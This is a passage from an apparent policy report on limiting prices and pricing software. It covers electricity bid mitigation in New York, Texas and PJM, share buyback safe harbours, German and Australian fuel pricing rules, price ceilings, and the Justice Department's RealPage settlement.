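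Fuel prices can change too quickly for a 90-day record to reflect, so owners may send NYISO a new fuel price along with a bid. They don't have to attach the invoice, but they must keep it and produce it on request. If an owner sends inaccurate prices that favour itself, NYISO stops using that owner's figures for 30 days, then 60 days for a second offence and 120 for any later one. If NYISO rejected a bid because its own fuel price was out of date, and the owner had reported the right one in time, it restores the original bid and recalculates the payment.

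### The conduct test and the impact test

A bid fails the conduct test if it is too far above the plant's reference level. In most of New York, the limit for bids to supply energy is 300% or $100 per MWh above that level, whichever is lower. Bids below $25 are exempt.

| Reference level | Limit with a 300% increase | Limit with a $100 increase | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 | $105 | $25, because of the exemption |
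| $20 | $80 | $120 | $80 |
| $40 | $160 | $140 | $140 |
| $100 | $400 | $200 | $200 |

The percentage sets the limit for plants with reference levels up to about $33, and the dollar amount sets it for more expensive ones. A plant with a reference level of $20 can therefore bid four times its estimated cost and pass.

If a bid fails the conduct test, the operator applies the impact test, comparing the market price under the actual bids with what the price would have been if the plant had bid its reference level. In the example, the $150 bid fails the conduct test because the smaller plant's limit is $140. It raises the market price by $10, from $50 to $60, so the operator would let it stand if the impact threshold were $20.

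ISO-NE generally changes an ordinary energy bid only if the bid fails both tests. It also applies structural tests of the seller's position in the market. One is whether the seller is pivotal, meaning that the market cannot meet demand without its plants. Unlike a simple price cap, these extra steps protect an owner whose expensive bid harmed nobody.

When a New York plant fails the tests, NYISO can replace its bid with the reference level, rather than just reducing it to the limit. An owner with a reference level of $40 can keep a bid of $139, but a bid of $141 may become $40. This gives owners a good reason to stay just inside the limit.

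In the example, the owner would lose nothing by staying within the limit, because any bid between $60 and $140 keeps the smaller plant out of the market and raises the price to $60, just as the bid of $150 did. The general limit therefore stops extreme bids but permits this case of withholding. Two owners could also both bid $139 and pass, even if each bid that much only because it expected the other to. ISO-NE lets owners see their own reference levels, which gives them less to coordinate on than a single published limit would. But owners of similar plants can probably guess each other's levels.

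### Tighter limits where few plants can compete

When the power lines into an area are full, customers there depend on a handful of local plants. NYISO calls places where this happens often, such as New York City, constrained areas. While the lines are full, the conduct threshold for a plant's real-time energy bids is the lower of the general threshold and one that NYISO calculates for the area. NYISO calculates the area threshold from the area's average price over the past 12 months, adjusted for fuel prices, and the number of hours in which the lines were full. The threshold for bids to start up a plant falls from 200% above the reference level to 50% above it.

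NYISO is even stricter when it must order a particular plant to run to maintain a reliable supply. Outside the constrained areas, if only one owner could meet the need, the plant may bid no more than 10% or $10 above its reference level, whichever is greater. A plant with a reference level of $40 can then bid at most $50 instead of $140, and NYISO replaces a higher bid without an impact test. The owner has no competitor, so NYISO has little reason to presume that a higher bid is justified.

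A limit on prices alone would be easy to avoid. An owner could bid the smaller plant at $40 and then report that it had broken down, which would have the same effect on the market as a bid of $150. NYISO also looks for this kind of behaviour, called physical withholding. In unconstrained areas, it flags a plant that holds back more than 10% of its capacity or more than 100 megawatts, unless the cause is a genuine breakdown or scheduled maintenance. It also sets thresholds for how long a plant takes to start, how long it must then run, and how quickly it can change its output, since an owner could misreport any of these to keep the plant out of the auction. A regulator of online shops would face the same problem if a seller kept its listed price low but ran out of stock or raised its delivery charge.

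### Texas gave generators a safe harbour

Texas has used a permitted region differently, as a safe harbour. State law forbids owners with market power from unreasonably restricting competition, but it does not specify how high they may bid. An owner that wanted a clearer limit could propose a voluntary mitigation plan to the state's Public Utility Commission. Until September 2023, following an approved plan was an absolute defence against a charge of abusing market power through any conduct the plan covered.

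Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025), written by the independent monitor of the Texas market, describes the plans of three large generators, Calpine, Luminant and NRG. Calpine's plan, approved in 2013, let it offer up to 10% of its fleet's dispatchable capacity at up to $500 per MWh, and another 5% at up to the market-wide cap, normally $5,000. Luminant's 2019 plan set similar limits for some of its gas plants, allowing offers of up to $500 for 12% of each plant's capacity and up to the cap for 3%.

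These prices are far above the cost of running a gas plant. But Texas does not pay generators separately for being available, as several other American markets do, so they have to recover the cost of building plants from the price of energy and reserves. Prices must sometimes rise well above running costs, or nobody would build plants. Potomac Economics thinks high bids are not needed to make this happen, because the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can raise prices automatically when reserves run low.

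The plans' terms for reserves caused problems. ERCOT pays some plants to stand ready in case it needs more power, and one type of reserve comes mostly from gas plants that can start within 30 minutes. Luminant's and Calpine's plans let them offer this reserve a day ahead at any price up to the market-wide cap. ERCOT then began buying much more of it, so a permission that had mattered little became valuable. The monitor raised concerns in 2022, and in March 2023 the commission changed all three plans. It limited Luminant's offers for this reserve to $20 per MWh, tied Calpine's to its offers for other reserves, and removed NRG's reserve offers from its plan.

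According to Potomac Economics, the commission had considerable leverage in these changes because its executive director could end any of the plans with three business days' notice, subject to the commission's approval. Without that clause, the generators could have kept an absolute defence for bids that were no longer harmless.

The Texas Legislature removed the absolute defence later that year. *Texas House Bill HB1500* (2023) requires the commission to consider whether a company followed its plan, both when deciding if the company broke the law and when setting the penalty. A generator that followed its plan can still be found in violation, but its compliance may help it avoid that finding or reduce its fine. The commission amended its rules to match in April 2024.

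The amendment contains no explanation for the change, but the dispute over reserves shows why an absolute defence was risky. Under the new law, the commission may approve a plan only if it is in the public interest, and must review the plan at least every two years and within 90 days of a change in wholesale market design. If the plan no longer serves the public interest, the commission must agree changes with the company or end the plan. A company that breaks its plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

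Companies lost some certainty as a result. NRG had already lost the part of its plan that covered reserves when it ended the plan in March 2024, for reasons that are unclear. Luminant's plan was due to end automatically when Texas began to buy energy and reserves together in real time. That system started in December 2025, and ERCOT (2026) confirms that it is now running. Calpine's plan has no end date, but a change of this kind also triggers the 90-day review.

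### What the market monitors found

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, also has bid limits based on cost. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) judged the energy market's results and the companies' behaviour competitive in 2025, but not the structure of local markets. According to the report, competitive results in electricity depend on effective limits on market power.

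The average price in 2025 was $50.73 per MWh, up 50% from $33.74 in 2024. Fuel and other materials accounted for 58.5% of the increase. The monitor also estimates the effect of markups, the differences between price-setting plants' bids and their stated costs. Bids above cost added $3.56 to the average price, the same as in 2024, while bids below cost lowered it by $3.72, for a net reduction of 16 cents.

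How strongly that result indicates competition depends on what counts as cost. PJM's rules let a plant add 10% to its costs in a cost-based bid. This allowance contributed $3.12 to the price, and maintenance costs contributed another $3.40. Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.35 of the price to market power, which is within a cent of the sum of these two amounts and the net markup. Some of the maintenance spending is surely a real cost. But if the stated costs are too high, a plant can bid above its true cost and still show a negative markup. The size of the permitted region then depends as much on how cost is defined as on the limit.

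The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also wants PJM to apply the limits more strictly. PJM tests whether an owner, together with two other large suppliers, is needed to meet demand. If so, the monitor would have PJM schedule the owner's plants using their cost-based bids. The monitor has recommended this as a high priority since 2024, but PJM has not adopted it.

The verdict on energy does not extend to PJM's capacity auctions, in which plants promise to be available in a future year. Joseph Bowring, the head of Monitoring Analytics, said the results of recent capacity auctions were not competitive, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. Between 2024 and 2025, the cost of capacity rose from $3.61 to $13.09 per MWh of electricity used.

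In Texas, the operator's software limits bids automatically, but only where full power lines leave too few local competitors. Even at the busiest times in 2024, it limited no more than about 0.2% of the capacity in use. The software does not separately test how much a bid affects prices, so some of the bids it limited were not raising prices much.

The small number of interventions could mean that owners were competing, or that the rule did not apply to most high bids. Potomac Economics found that at least one supplier was pivotal in 63% of all hours in 2024, up from 50% in 2023. The figure was above 90% in the quarter of hours with the highest demand left after wind and solar power. A pivotal owner can raise prices but does not always have a reason to, because an owner that has already sold its output at a fixed price gains little when the market price rises.

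Potomac Economics therefore also looked for signs of withholding. It counted electricity that running plants did not produce even though the market price was at least $30 per MWh above their estimated cost. This happened in about 32% of hours, although the amounts were very small. It also checked whether large suppliers had more breakdowns than small ones when demand was high, and found no cause for concern.

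The monitor concluded that the Texas market had generally performed competitively in 2024, but was concerned about the number of bids well above competitive levels. It suggested examining the voluntary plans more closely and setting limits that would apply beyond local bottlenecks. Some of the output that power plants held back may have been output that the plans allowed them to price at $500 or more.

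Prices in 2025 are weak evidence of whether the limits worked. *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026) reports that the full cost of electricity rose by only 13.8%, although the price of natural gas rose by 61%. The extra charge that ERCOT adds when reserves are short averaged 2 cents per MWh, the lowest since it began. McDonald attributes these results to a surplus of supply, much of it from new solar plants and batteries. When there is plenty of spare capacity, an owner that bids too high usually loses the sale.

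None of these figures shows what owners would have bid without limits. Competitive results might mean that the rules deter high bids or that owners would have competed anyway. Comparing bids just before and after an operator changed a threshold, or checking whether bids bunch just below it, would make it easier to tell which.

### When a limit spreads beyond its purpose

Bid rules can also do harm if regulators keep extending them. *MOPR Madness* (Macey and Ward, 2021) traces the history of minimum bids in auctions for future capacity. Some companies own plants and also buy capacity for their customers. One that buys more than it sells can gain by bidding its plants below cost, because this lowers the price of everything it buys. From 2006, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved minimum bids to prevent this.

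The early rules applied only to companies that had both a reason to push prices down and the ability to do it. In 2011, PJM dropped the impact test and the requirement that the bidder be a net buyer, and began to apply the minimum bid to plants with state subsidies. By 2018, according to Macey and Ward, FERC was treating any income from outside the wholesale markets it regulated as a problem. A wind farm with a state subsidy might have to bid as if the subsidy did not exist, and could lose to an older plant that cost customers more.

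Macey and Ward call this "administrative creep". They argue that it made consumers pay for capacity they did not need and protected existing generators from new competitors, and that FERC never produced evidence that buyers were manipulating the auctions. Plant owners could ask for an exemption based on their own costs, but few did. Macey and Ward would prefer breaking up companies that both generate and distribute power, or prosecuting actual manipulation.

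Minimum bids differ from limits on high bids in whom a mistake hurts first. A minimum stops sellers from offering low prices, so a mistake costs buyers money directly. A maximum that is too strict hurts sellers first, and buyers later if nobody builds new plants. But a maximum could be extended to harmless conduct in the same way, and this is much easier without an impact test, because the regulator no longer has to show that a bid affected anyone.

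### Why shops are harder than power plants

Electricity has several features that make reference levels possible, the most obvious being that regulators can estimate a plant's costs. A gas plant's marginal cost depends mostly on the price of gas, which is public, and on how efficiently the plant burns it, which engineers can measure. NYISO can also ask for invoices. Hartline's audit was so lenient because a wide range of costs was believable. This information narrows that range, although PJM's 10% allowance shows that it does not remove the problem.

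The product is also uniform, since one megawatt-hour is as good as another at the same place and time. Competition therefore pushes bids towards marginal cost, and an operator that knows a plant's cost has a good estimate of its competitive bid. Cost is a much worse guide in a market with differentiated products. Suppose a regulator applied New York's 300% rule to the two sellers from the earlier example, using their costs of 0.10 and 0.20 as reference levels. Seller 1 would be limited to 0.40 and could not charge its competitive price of 0.50, while seller 2 would be limited to 0.80 and could charge the monopoly price of 0.66. No single percentage works for both sellers. A 400% increase would let seller 1 charge 0.50, but it would raise seller 2's limit to 1.00, the most any buyer would pay.

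Past prices could substitute for costs, and NYISO prefers a plant's own past bids when it has enough of them. It uses bids from competitive periods, which are common in electricity markets because the same plant may face dozens of rivals on a mild spring afternoon and hardly any during a heatwave. But two petrol stations in a small town face each other every day, and if they have been colluding for years, their records contain no competitive period from which to calculate a reference level.

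The central auction matters as much as the data. The operator receives every bid, and ISO-NE gives its monitors access to all of them. The operator can therefore calculate what the price would have been with a different bid, and change the bid before anyone pays. Online shops don't sell through a central auction, so an authority would have to estimate demand, probably months later, and then decide whether to order refunds. It would also have no simple way to compensate a seller it had wrongly accused, whereas NYISO can restore the bid and pay the difference.

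Some retail markets are more like electricity markets than others. Petrol's costs are easy to track, and the product is much the same at every station. A large online marketplace sees every seller's price and every sale on its site, so it could in principle test prices much as a grid operator tests bids. But a marketplace usually earns a commission on each sale and may sell goods itself, whereas ISO-NE's rules require its monitors to be independent of the companies whose bids they check.

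## What do limits on the level and timing of prices do in other markets?

Regulators of stock exchanges and petrol stations limit prices without estimating what each seller would charge under competition, which required so much data in electricity. They base their limits on recent market prices or the time of day. Such rules are much easier to check, but they don't always lower prices. German stations earned more on petrol, at least at first, after a 2026 law allowed them only one price rise a day.

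### Share buybacks

A company that buys its own shares adds to demand and may push up their price, even if it only wants to return cash to investors. It therefore risks an accusation of market manipulation. In 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b-18, a voluntary safe harbour for companies that keep within four limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purchases of certain equity securities by the issuer and others* (2022) sets them out:

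| | Limit on the company | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Use one broker or dealer a day | Appearing to be several buyers |
| Timing | Don't make the day's first purchase, or buy in the last 10 minutes (30 for less actively traded shares) | Moving the opening or closing price |
| Price | Pay no more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher | Leading the price upwards |
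| Volume | Buy no more than 25% of average daily trading over the past four weeks | Dominating the market |

If a million of a company's shares change hands on an average day, the company may buy up to 250,000 a day. If the highest outside bid is $50.00 and the last outside sale was at $50.02, it may pay up to $50.02. Once a week, it may buy one large block instead of keeping to the volume limit. A company that breaks any of the four limits loses protection for all of that day's purchases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020).

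The rule doesn't make those purchases illegal or create a presumption that they were manipulative. The SEC repeated in 2002 that, even under the safe harbour, a company can still be liable for fraud if it buys shares while it knows good news that the public doesn't. A safe harbour for pricing agents could similarly exclude agreements between firms.

Compliance with these exact limits is hard to check from public disclosures. eCFR's *Purchases of equity securities by the issuer and affiliated purchasers* requires companies to disclose their buybacks, but only as monthly totals and average prices. A company could exceed the daily volume limit once and still report a monthly total far below what the limit allows. The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 that would have required daily figures, but a federal appeals court struck it down that December. Investigators therefore need the broker's trading records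 to check a particular day.

The price limit works because many other people trade the same shares, so the company can follow their bids but not lead them. When two pricing agents collude, neither one's price can serve as an independent comparison for the other's, because each depends on the other.

### Accepted practices and trading bands

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation lets national financial authorities accept practices that might otherwise count as manipulation. France and Spain have accepted liquidity contracts, in which a company pays a broker to buy and sell its shares so investors can more easily find someone to trade with. Before accepting a practice, an authority has to consider how transparent it is and whether supply and demand can still set the price. It must also notify ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, which publishes an opinion. The authority must review the practice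 at least every two years, and brokers keep records of the trades so it can check them.

A trader who relies on an accepted practice must also have a legitimate reason for the trade. A similar condition would help against firms that collude while staying inside a permitted region. But a review every two years would be too slow for a pricing agent that keeps learning.

Trading bands protect against sudden price swings, whatever their cause. The United States introduced its current system, Limit Up-Limit Down, after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when some shares lost almost all their value within minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band during most of the day is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, exchanges may not carry out trades below $95 or above $105. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds,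 trading stops for five minutes. The exchanges' systems block trades outside the band, so nobody has to look for breaches afterwards.

These bands limit how fast prices can change but not what level they can reach, since the average moves with the market. Two sellers who could change their prices by only 5% per step could still climb from 0.50 to 0.60 in four steps. Seller 1 would need three steps to cut its price from 0.60 to 0.52 to undercut seller 2, who could respond after the first. A band like this would therefore hinder the undercutting that breaks up collusion but hardly slow patient agents in reaching high prices.

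### One price rise a day at German petrol stations

In 2011, Austria limited petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Germany adopted the same rule during the energy crisis that followed the start of the Iran war in 2026. The German law, *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on 1 April and allows fines of up to €100,000. It covers stations that set their own prices and companies that set prices for other stations, whether a person or a program chose the price.

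Before the rule, German petrol stations changed their prices about 22 times a day, in up to eight cycles of a sharp rise followed by small cuts. The rule reduced these to one cycle a day. By September, stations were changing prices about eight times a day, the economist Justus Haucap said in Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). Drivers could compare prices more easily but did not necessarily pay less.

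A station has good reason to start high at noon, because it can cut its price minutes later but can't raise it for 24 hours. The rule also lets stations punish a rival's cut immediately by matching it. A station that undercuts may therefore get only a few minutes of extra sales, and then no station can raise its price again until the next noon.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 German stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. Margins on petrol, measured as the price without taxes minus the wholesale price, rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, or about €2.50 to €3 on a 50-litre tank before VAT. Margins were lower between 4 a.m. and noon and higher from noon to midnight. The increase was about 1 cent smaller at the major brands than at other stations, and weak or absent in eastern Germany.

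This is a short before-and-after comparison during an energy crisis, so some of the changes may have had causes other than the rule. Retail prices often lag behind wholesale prices, for instance, so a fall in wholesale prices can widen the margin for a while. Diesel margins did not change significantly, although the same rule applied to diesel. Jung and colleagues also found that the effect weakened over time. The government told the Bundestag that the gap between pump and wholesale prices jumped on 1 April and again on 8 April, then fell back to about its level in late March.

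The study is therefore good evidence that the rule did not make petrol cheaper at first, but weak evidence that it made petrol permanently more expensive. In August, independent stations called for the rule to be abolished, which they probably would not have done if it had given them a lasting gain of 5 cents. Prices also varied more within the day. According to the motoring club ADAC, diesel in September cost 17 cents a litre more at the day's peak than at its lowest, a bigger gap than before the rule. Prices were lowest late in the morning, when most people are at work.

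Stations must report each price rise to a national database within five minutes. The database office passes suspected breaches to the German states, which impose the fines. It recorded thousands of suspected breaches, including some gross violations, technical errors and price rises a few minutes after noon. Funk (2026) reported in *Gegen 12-Uhr Regel verstoßen* that the first state had penalised stations by July. A rule about timing is easy to test against this kind of data, but somebody still has to decide which late price rises deserve a fine.

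Jung and colleagues describe the evidence from Austria's longer record as inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices. Austria also publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, while Germany publishes them all, so each Austrian station has a reason to be in the cheaper half. In a theoretical model from 2014, Martin Obradovits showed how the Austrian rule could hurt drivers even if sellers earned no more, because some drivers would go to the trouble of waiting for the price to fall.

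### Western Australia holds prices for a day

Western Australia's rule restricts price cuts as well as rises. Since 2001, petrol stations in Perth and many other places have had to tell the state each afternoon what they will charge the next day, then hold that price for 24 hours from 6 a.m. The state publishes the new prices that afternoon, so drivers can decide whether to fill up today or tomorrow. Stations choose their prices without seeing what their rivals will charge the next day, so none can react first, whether a program or a manager sets its prices.

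In 2007, Australia's competition authority estimated that petrol margins in Perth had fallen by about 1.9 cents a litre relative to the big eastern cities since the rule began. But supermarket chains expanded into petrol in the same years, which may explain part of the fall.

Later evidence is less favourable. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019) studied 15 years of prices at every petrol station in Perth and found that the leading chains moved the market to higher margins over about three years. BP experimented with raising its prices on Thursdays, and its rivals gradually learned to do the same. The chains also came to cut prices by a steady amount each day between these increases. People set these prices at a time when pricing agents were uncommon, and everyone in the market could see the prices.

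A day's delay is too short to prevent such coordination. Under the daily rule, a firm that undercuts its rivals benefits for a day instead of minutes, but the price war that follows can last for months. A firm that expects to be in business next year will not risk that for one day's extra profit.

### When a ceiling becomes the price

A ceiling limits prices, but sellers may treat it as a target. The best-known evidence comes from Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango's 2003 study of American credit cards. In the early 1980s many states capped the interest rate on card debt, most commonly at 18%, and many banks charged exactly the cap.

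Banks can charge the cap without colluding. A bank with high costs might want to charge 20% but be held to 18% by the cap. If it would charge 16% under competition, however, the cap doesn't constrain it, and its rate of 18% is harder to explain. Knittel and Stango built a statistical model that uses banks' costs and market conditions to separate the two cases. They concluded that tacit collusion at caps above the competitive rate was common in the early 1980s. It became harder to sustain later in the decade as banks began to compete nationally.

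Other evidence is mixed. Robert DeYoung and Ronnie Phillips found that the prices of payday loans in Colorado drifted up towards the legal ceiling between 2000 and 2006. But when Dirk Engelmann and Wieland Müller (2011) designed a laboratory experiment to make collusion easy, pairs of sellers with a price ceiling colluded no more than pairs without one. A ceiling probably helps sellers who can already collude but have trouble settling on a price, and does little for the rest.

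A price ceiling is most likely to help sellers collude when it is well above the competitive price, a few sellers can see each other's prices, and customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. Collusion is also more likely if every seller would earn more at the ceiling than under competition. If a regulator capped both sellers in the two-seller market at 0.60 and both charged the cap, seller 2 would earn 0.128 a round, up from 0.114 under competition. Seller 1 would earn 0.160, the same as under competition, so it would have almost no reason to cooperate. Separate caps of 0.60 and 0.66 would help them collude much more, because each cap would match that seller's collusive price. Tailoring limits to each seller's costs makes them fairer, but it can also make them more useful to a cartel if the regulator sets them too high and publishes them.

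Governments have recently begun limiting fuel prices again. News.at's *Zweimonatige Spritpreisbremse tritt in Kraft* (2026) describes an Austrian measure for October and November 2026 that combined a fuel tax cut of 6.7 cents a litre with a limit that took 3.5 cents a litre off margins. With 20% VAT, the two add up to about 12 cents a litre at the pump, the saving the government promised.

On 2 December, Germany's cabinet approved drafts for a temporary maximum fuel price, which it wants to introduce in January. Koch (2026), in *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet*, reports that the ceiling is meant to limit stations' profits in an emergency, and that economists doubt it will help much. According to n-tv's *Regierung will "dynamischen Spritpreisdeckel" einführen* (2026), the ceiling would move with the market. Costs would therefore not overtake it, as they can with a fixed ceiling. But every station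 would learn each new maximum at the same moment, and if the permitted margin were generous, a pricing agent could follow it automatically.

Further up the supply chain, Germany's March law forbids fuel suppliers with market power from charging prices that unreasonably exceed their costs, and makes them prove those costs to the competition authority. Costs that would not arise under competition don't count. In Hartline's audit, by contrast, the seller gets the benefit of any doubt about its costs. The German approach gives suppliers a reason to disclose their costs, though a supplier with poor records could lose its case even if its price was fair.

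Italy tried to limit prices set by algorithms in particular. A decree of August 2023 banned airlines from using dynamic pricing on domestic flights to the islands during peak season or a national emergency if it led to fares 200% above the flight's average. After airlines objected, parliament dropped the ban in October and instead gave the competition authority power to impose remedies after a market investigation. The authority opened an investigation into fares to Sicily and Sardinia that November. The original limit was also flawed because it depended on the airlines' average fare, so airlines that raised all their fares together would have raised the limit too.

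### Should regulators slow down pricing software?

The economist Alexander MacKay and the law professor Samuel Weinstein argue for limiting how software sets prices rather than how much it charges. They build on a theory by MacKay and Zach Brown that fast software, or software committed to a fixed rule, can raise prices without collusion. Competition law has no remedy for this, since a single firm can cause it by installing better software.

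MacKay and Weinstein reject price caps as too disruptive and expensive, and prefer limits that a regulator could enforce without knowing the competitive price. One proposal is to make all sellers in a market change their prices at the same time, say once a day at 6 a.m., so that the regulator would only have to check when prices changed. The other is to ban pricing programs from using rivals' prices, while still letting them respond to demand, stock and the season. Somebody would have to inspect each program to enforce that ban, so MacKay and Weinstein think the timing rule is better for most markets at present.

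The timing rule would be effective against a single fast seller, because slower rivals would no longer have to expect an instant response. It is less promising against collusion. MacKay and Weinstein partly concede this, saying that simultaneous pricing might make collusion easier. Perth's petrol stations have had almost exactly this rule since 2001, and their margins still rose once the chains had learned to coordinate. Similarly, the memoryless agents in Conjeaud et al. kept prices high only when they repriced together.

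A ban on using rivals' prices would not help against sellers like those in Wu and Zeevi's simulations, who reached high prices by ignoring their rivals. It would also stop a shop from automatically matching a cheaper competitor. MacKay and Weinstein reply that firms could still lower prices by adjusting the program's settings over time. That is reasonable to expect of a large retailer with a pricing team, but less so of a small seller who bought the software to avoid such work.

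The most common objection to slower pricing is that it delays price cuts too. If both sellers' costs fell by 0.1, competition would lower their prices by about 0.06, but under a daily rule buyers might wait until the next morning for the cut. The same delay protects buyers when costs rise, so for petrol the two effects may roughly cancel out over a year. They would not cancel out for goods that lose value quickly, because a hotel with empty rooms at 8 p.m. or a supermarket with bread that will be stale tomorrow needs to cut its price today.

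Austria and Germany avoid this problem by restricting only price rises. But a seller that can cut its price at any time can also retaliate at any time, so their rule preserves the threat that discourages undercutting. Western Australia's rule delays both retaliation and discounts. A regulator could exempt clearance sales and perishable goods from a daily rule, or give each seller a different, random time to reprice. Random times would be much less effective against agents with a memory than against simple ones.

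## Who could set permitted regions, and what rules exist for pricing software?

A competition authority can set a permitted region only if the law lets it impose rules on firms that have not broken the law. Britain and Germany have given their authorities this power, while the American agencies and the European Commission usually need a case against particular firms. Existing rules for pricing software mostly limit its data and features, and hardly any limit the prices it sets.

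### Authorities that don't have to prove a violation

Britain's CMA can open a market investigation when it suspects that a market feature harms competition. The feature can be something firms do, even if it is legal. If the CMA finds harm, it can order firms to change how they trade, to sell plants or divisions, and in some cases to limit their prices. The CMA said in March 2026 that it may be able to remedy coordination this way without establishing whether the firms had a common understanding. It could therefore act against two sellers whose agents had settled at 0.60 and 0.66 by themselves.

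The CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power in the cement market in 2014. It concluded that Britain's three largest producers were coordinating, but did not accuse them of running a cartel. It required one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant so that a new competitor could enter the market. It also delayed the release of production and sales figures by at least three months, so that producers could not quickly check each other's market shares. Finally, it stopped producers from sending all their customers the same letter announcing a price rise, but it did not set the price of cement.

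The CMA normally has 18 months to complete a market investigation. It can extend this by six months, and the remedies take longer still. Firms may replace their pricing agents several times in that period, so an order that named particular software would soon be out of date. The CMA would have to write the order in terms of data, features or prices.

Germany gave its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, a similar power in November 2023, in section 32f of its competition act. If the authority studies a sector and finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, it can order remedies without proving a violation, provided its other powers seem inadequate. The section lists uniform or coordinated behaviour as a possible cause of disruption, and the remedies it lists include a ban on disclosing information in ways that make parallel behaviour easier. The authority opened its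 first case under the section in 2025, over the published price quotations that wholesale fuel contracts refer to.

Regulators of single industries often have the broadest powers. American electricity markets can limit bids because FERC can replace any wholesale rate or rule it finds unjust or unreasonable, even if no one has broken competition law. But most markets where firms use pricing agents, such as hotels and online shops, have no such regulator.

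### Authorities that work through cases

The US Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act in court. It can publish guidelines on how it will use its powers, but they don't bind judges or private plaintiffs. Harrington suggested in 2018 that the FTC could ban collusive pricing programs as an unfair method of competition. However, in a 2024 case about contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor, a federal court in Texas ruled that the FTC has no power to make general rules of this kind. The FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. It can still sue one firm at a time, as it has done with Amazon.

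The European Commission can investigate a whole sector, but must then bring a case to change what firms do. In 2020 it considered asking for a power like the CMA's. Instead, it proposed the Digital Markets Act, which now regulates a few very large platforms.

Cases can still produce rules that look like permitted regions. In 2016, the Commission was concerned that 14 container shipping lines were using public announcements of price rises to test each other's intentions. The lines had been announcing only the size of each increase, so customers learned little about what they would pay. The lines promised to include the main parts of the total price in future announcements, to make them no more than 31 days before the prices took effect, and not to charge more than the announced price. The Commission closed the case without finding a violation. The promises left each line free to choose its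 own price, but they covered only those 14 firms and lasted three years.

### The safety zones that America withdrew

The American agencies once had something close to a permitted region for sharing data. In 1993, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidance for healthcare providers that wanted to take part in surveys of prices and wages. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

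| Condition | What it guarded against |
|---|---|
| A third party, such as a trade association or consultant, manages the survey | Direct contact between competitors |
| The data are more than three months old | Firms checking each other's current prices |
| At least five providers contribute to each statistic | Firms working out one rival's figure |
| No provider accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | An average that mostly reflects one firm |
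| The results are too aggregated to identify any provider | Firms recognising a particular rival |

Firms in other industries came to rely on these "safety zones" too. The two sellers in the earlier example could not have used one, because when a survey covers only two firms, each can subtract its own price from the total to find the other's.

The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Officials said the guidance was out of date and that software had made old data more valuable. They were also concerned about third parties, because a software vendor that collects competitors' data may use it to recommend prices to all of them.

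The research on American rents helps explain why using old data no longer offers much protection. A three-month delay does make it harder to punish undercutting, because landlords can't use old rents to spot a rival's recent cut. But a program trained on many landlords' records could learn that tenants are much less likely to leave when every building raises its rent, as Calder-Wang and Kim estimated. It could then recommend higher rents even if every record was a year old.

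The withdrawal removed an assurance that firms had used for 30 years, though it did not make surveys illegal. The agencies did not offer a new assurance at the time. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage is the clearest statement since then of what the department will accept.

### What RealPage's software may still use

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully shared confidential data through RealPage's software and had agreed with RealPage to align their prices. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

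The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between training, when RealPage builds its models from past data, and running, when the software recommends a rent for a particular building. While running, the software may use the landlord's own records and public information, such as advertised rents, but generally not confidential data from other owners' buildings.

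An exception for new buildings lets RealPage's software use another owner's data when a building has less than two years of its own, but only if the building's owner has nothing comparable. The other owner's data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not give the same data to different owners in one area. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presents this exception as a way to let smaller owners use the software without competitors sharing the same inputs.

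Training data from other owners must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force. The department chose these limits because 12 months is the most common lease length in America and only about 7% of leases are longer. RealPage may use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved an offer. It may not use them to calculate a market rent.

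Its three existing models also must not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and any new model trained on other owners' confidential data must not distinguish between areas within the country. Landlords compete within a city, so these limits should keep a model from learning much about one local market.

The judgment also bars RealPage from showing one landlord another's confidential data, no matter how old, aggregated or anonymous the data is. RealPage may not run new surveys of landlords to help set rents, or lead discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings. A survey that met every condition of the old safety zones could therefore break this judgment.

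The department states that limits on confidential data require a separate analysis of each industry, and it does not offer 12 months as a general standard. A year is a natural period for leases, but a regulator cannot use it to work out the right delay for petrol stations that change their prices several times a day.

### Features that favoured higher rents

According to the complaint, RealPage's software also contained special rules that overrode its models in ways that tended to push rents up. The judgment changes several features:

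| Feature | New limit |
|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance of recommended rents | Each landlord must choose its own settings, including the largest rise or fall |
| Cap on daily changes in the recommended rent | The landlord chooses one percentage, which applies equally to rises and falls |
| Highest and lowest rents in a suggested range | The landlord must be able to let recommendations fall below the range as far as they can rise above it |
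| Target number of leases | The software may not reduce it, except to round to a whole number |
| Higher rents once a building reaches its target occupancy | The software may use only that building's own information |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage may not obstruct it, or reward landlords for accepting |

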